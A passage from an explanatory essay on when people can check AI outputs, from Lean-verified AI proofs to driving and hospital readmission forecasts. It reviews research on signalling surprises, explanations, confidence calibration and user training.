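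Mathematicians can accept such results because of Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does, but it doesn't matter how strange the proof is. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Lean certified the proof, apparently before any human had understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called its central construction "alien craziness". Outsiders can also repeat the check. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that one person has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof of another result, on the fewest operations needed for a Fourier transform.

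Checking a proof does not help anyone predict the next one, and Aaronson expects that understanding the new results may take years. But using a correct theorem before understanding it harms no one.

Driving and medicine seldom allow this kind of check. While a proof can be checked at any time, a car that has to brake for a pedestrian must do so before its driver can confirm that someone is there. Software can test in advance whether a planned path would hit any object the car has detected, but not whether the car has missed one.

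The doctor may have an hour to consider the readmission forecast, but nothing available that day can settle whether the patient will return within a month. By contrast, a pharmacist can recalculate a dose, and a laboratory can repeat a surprising blood test. In these cases a hospital can tolerate a system that surprises its staff, provided that they have time to check.

### Ways to keep the useful surprises

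When people cannot fully check an output, a designer can still try to keep helpful surprises, for example by having the system conform in routine cases and signal any departure. An autonomous car might drive as its passenger expects and show a warning before an unusual manoeuvre. The apartment-price experiments give this approach some support, since a note pointing out unusual apartments almost removed the harm done by showing the formula. However, research on alarms suggests that people will ignore such signals unless they are right most of the time.

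Signals can also hinder people. In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues labelled an AI's suggested face locations "Certain" or "Uncertain". They dropped the labels because they confused the annotators and complicated the task. A system may also signal too rarely. Shi and colleagues tested a method in which Gemini split each question into parts and left the uncertain ones for the person. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person.

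A system can also explain a departure from expectations before acting on it, as a robot does in model reconciliation. This takes time, and it works best when the explanation contains facts that settle the question. Berger and colleagues re-analysed 74 studies and found that explanations were associated with better results only when participants also learned the right answers. Teams given both did somewhat better than their better member alone (*g* = 0.3), though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no gain. Teams given only explanations did clearly worse than their better member (*g* = −0.31). These results compare different studies, and they do not show whether explanations work better before an action than after it.

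A system can also show how confident it is, so that people know which surprises to take seriously. Calibration alone is not enough for this, because the system also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues divided their pairs into thirds by how much the two members differed in this ability. The average gain rose from 2.1 points in the third with the smallest difference to 5.8 in the third with the largest.

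Current models' confidence is only a moderate guide to whether their answers are right. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's stated confidence had a 73% chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, compared with 68% for Gemini's. Shi and colleagues also tried several rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help. Even the best rule for each combination, picked with hindsight, did on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources.

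The remaining option is to change the expectations by training the user. Berger and colleagues looked for signs of learning in three studies that had recorded every decision. Participants learned to follow a better AI over time only when the task gave them useful clues about whom to believe.

Practice with a cautious system may teach people the wrong habits. Xu and colleagues' annotators first worked with AI suggestions, then marked faces in another 12 videos without them. Those who had used the AI that suggested only likely faces showed signs that it had harmed their skills. For the readmission tool, a hospital could avoid both this harm and the long wait for outcomes by training doctors on past patients who had not been in the support programme. The cases should include some where the tool was right and most doctors were wrong, since doctors would otherwise be most likely to override those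 forecasts.
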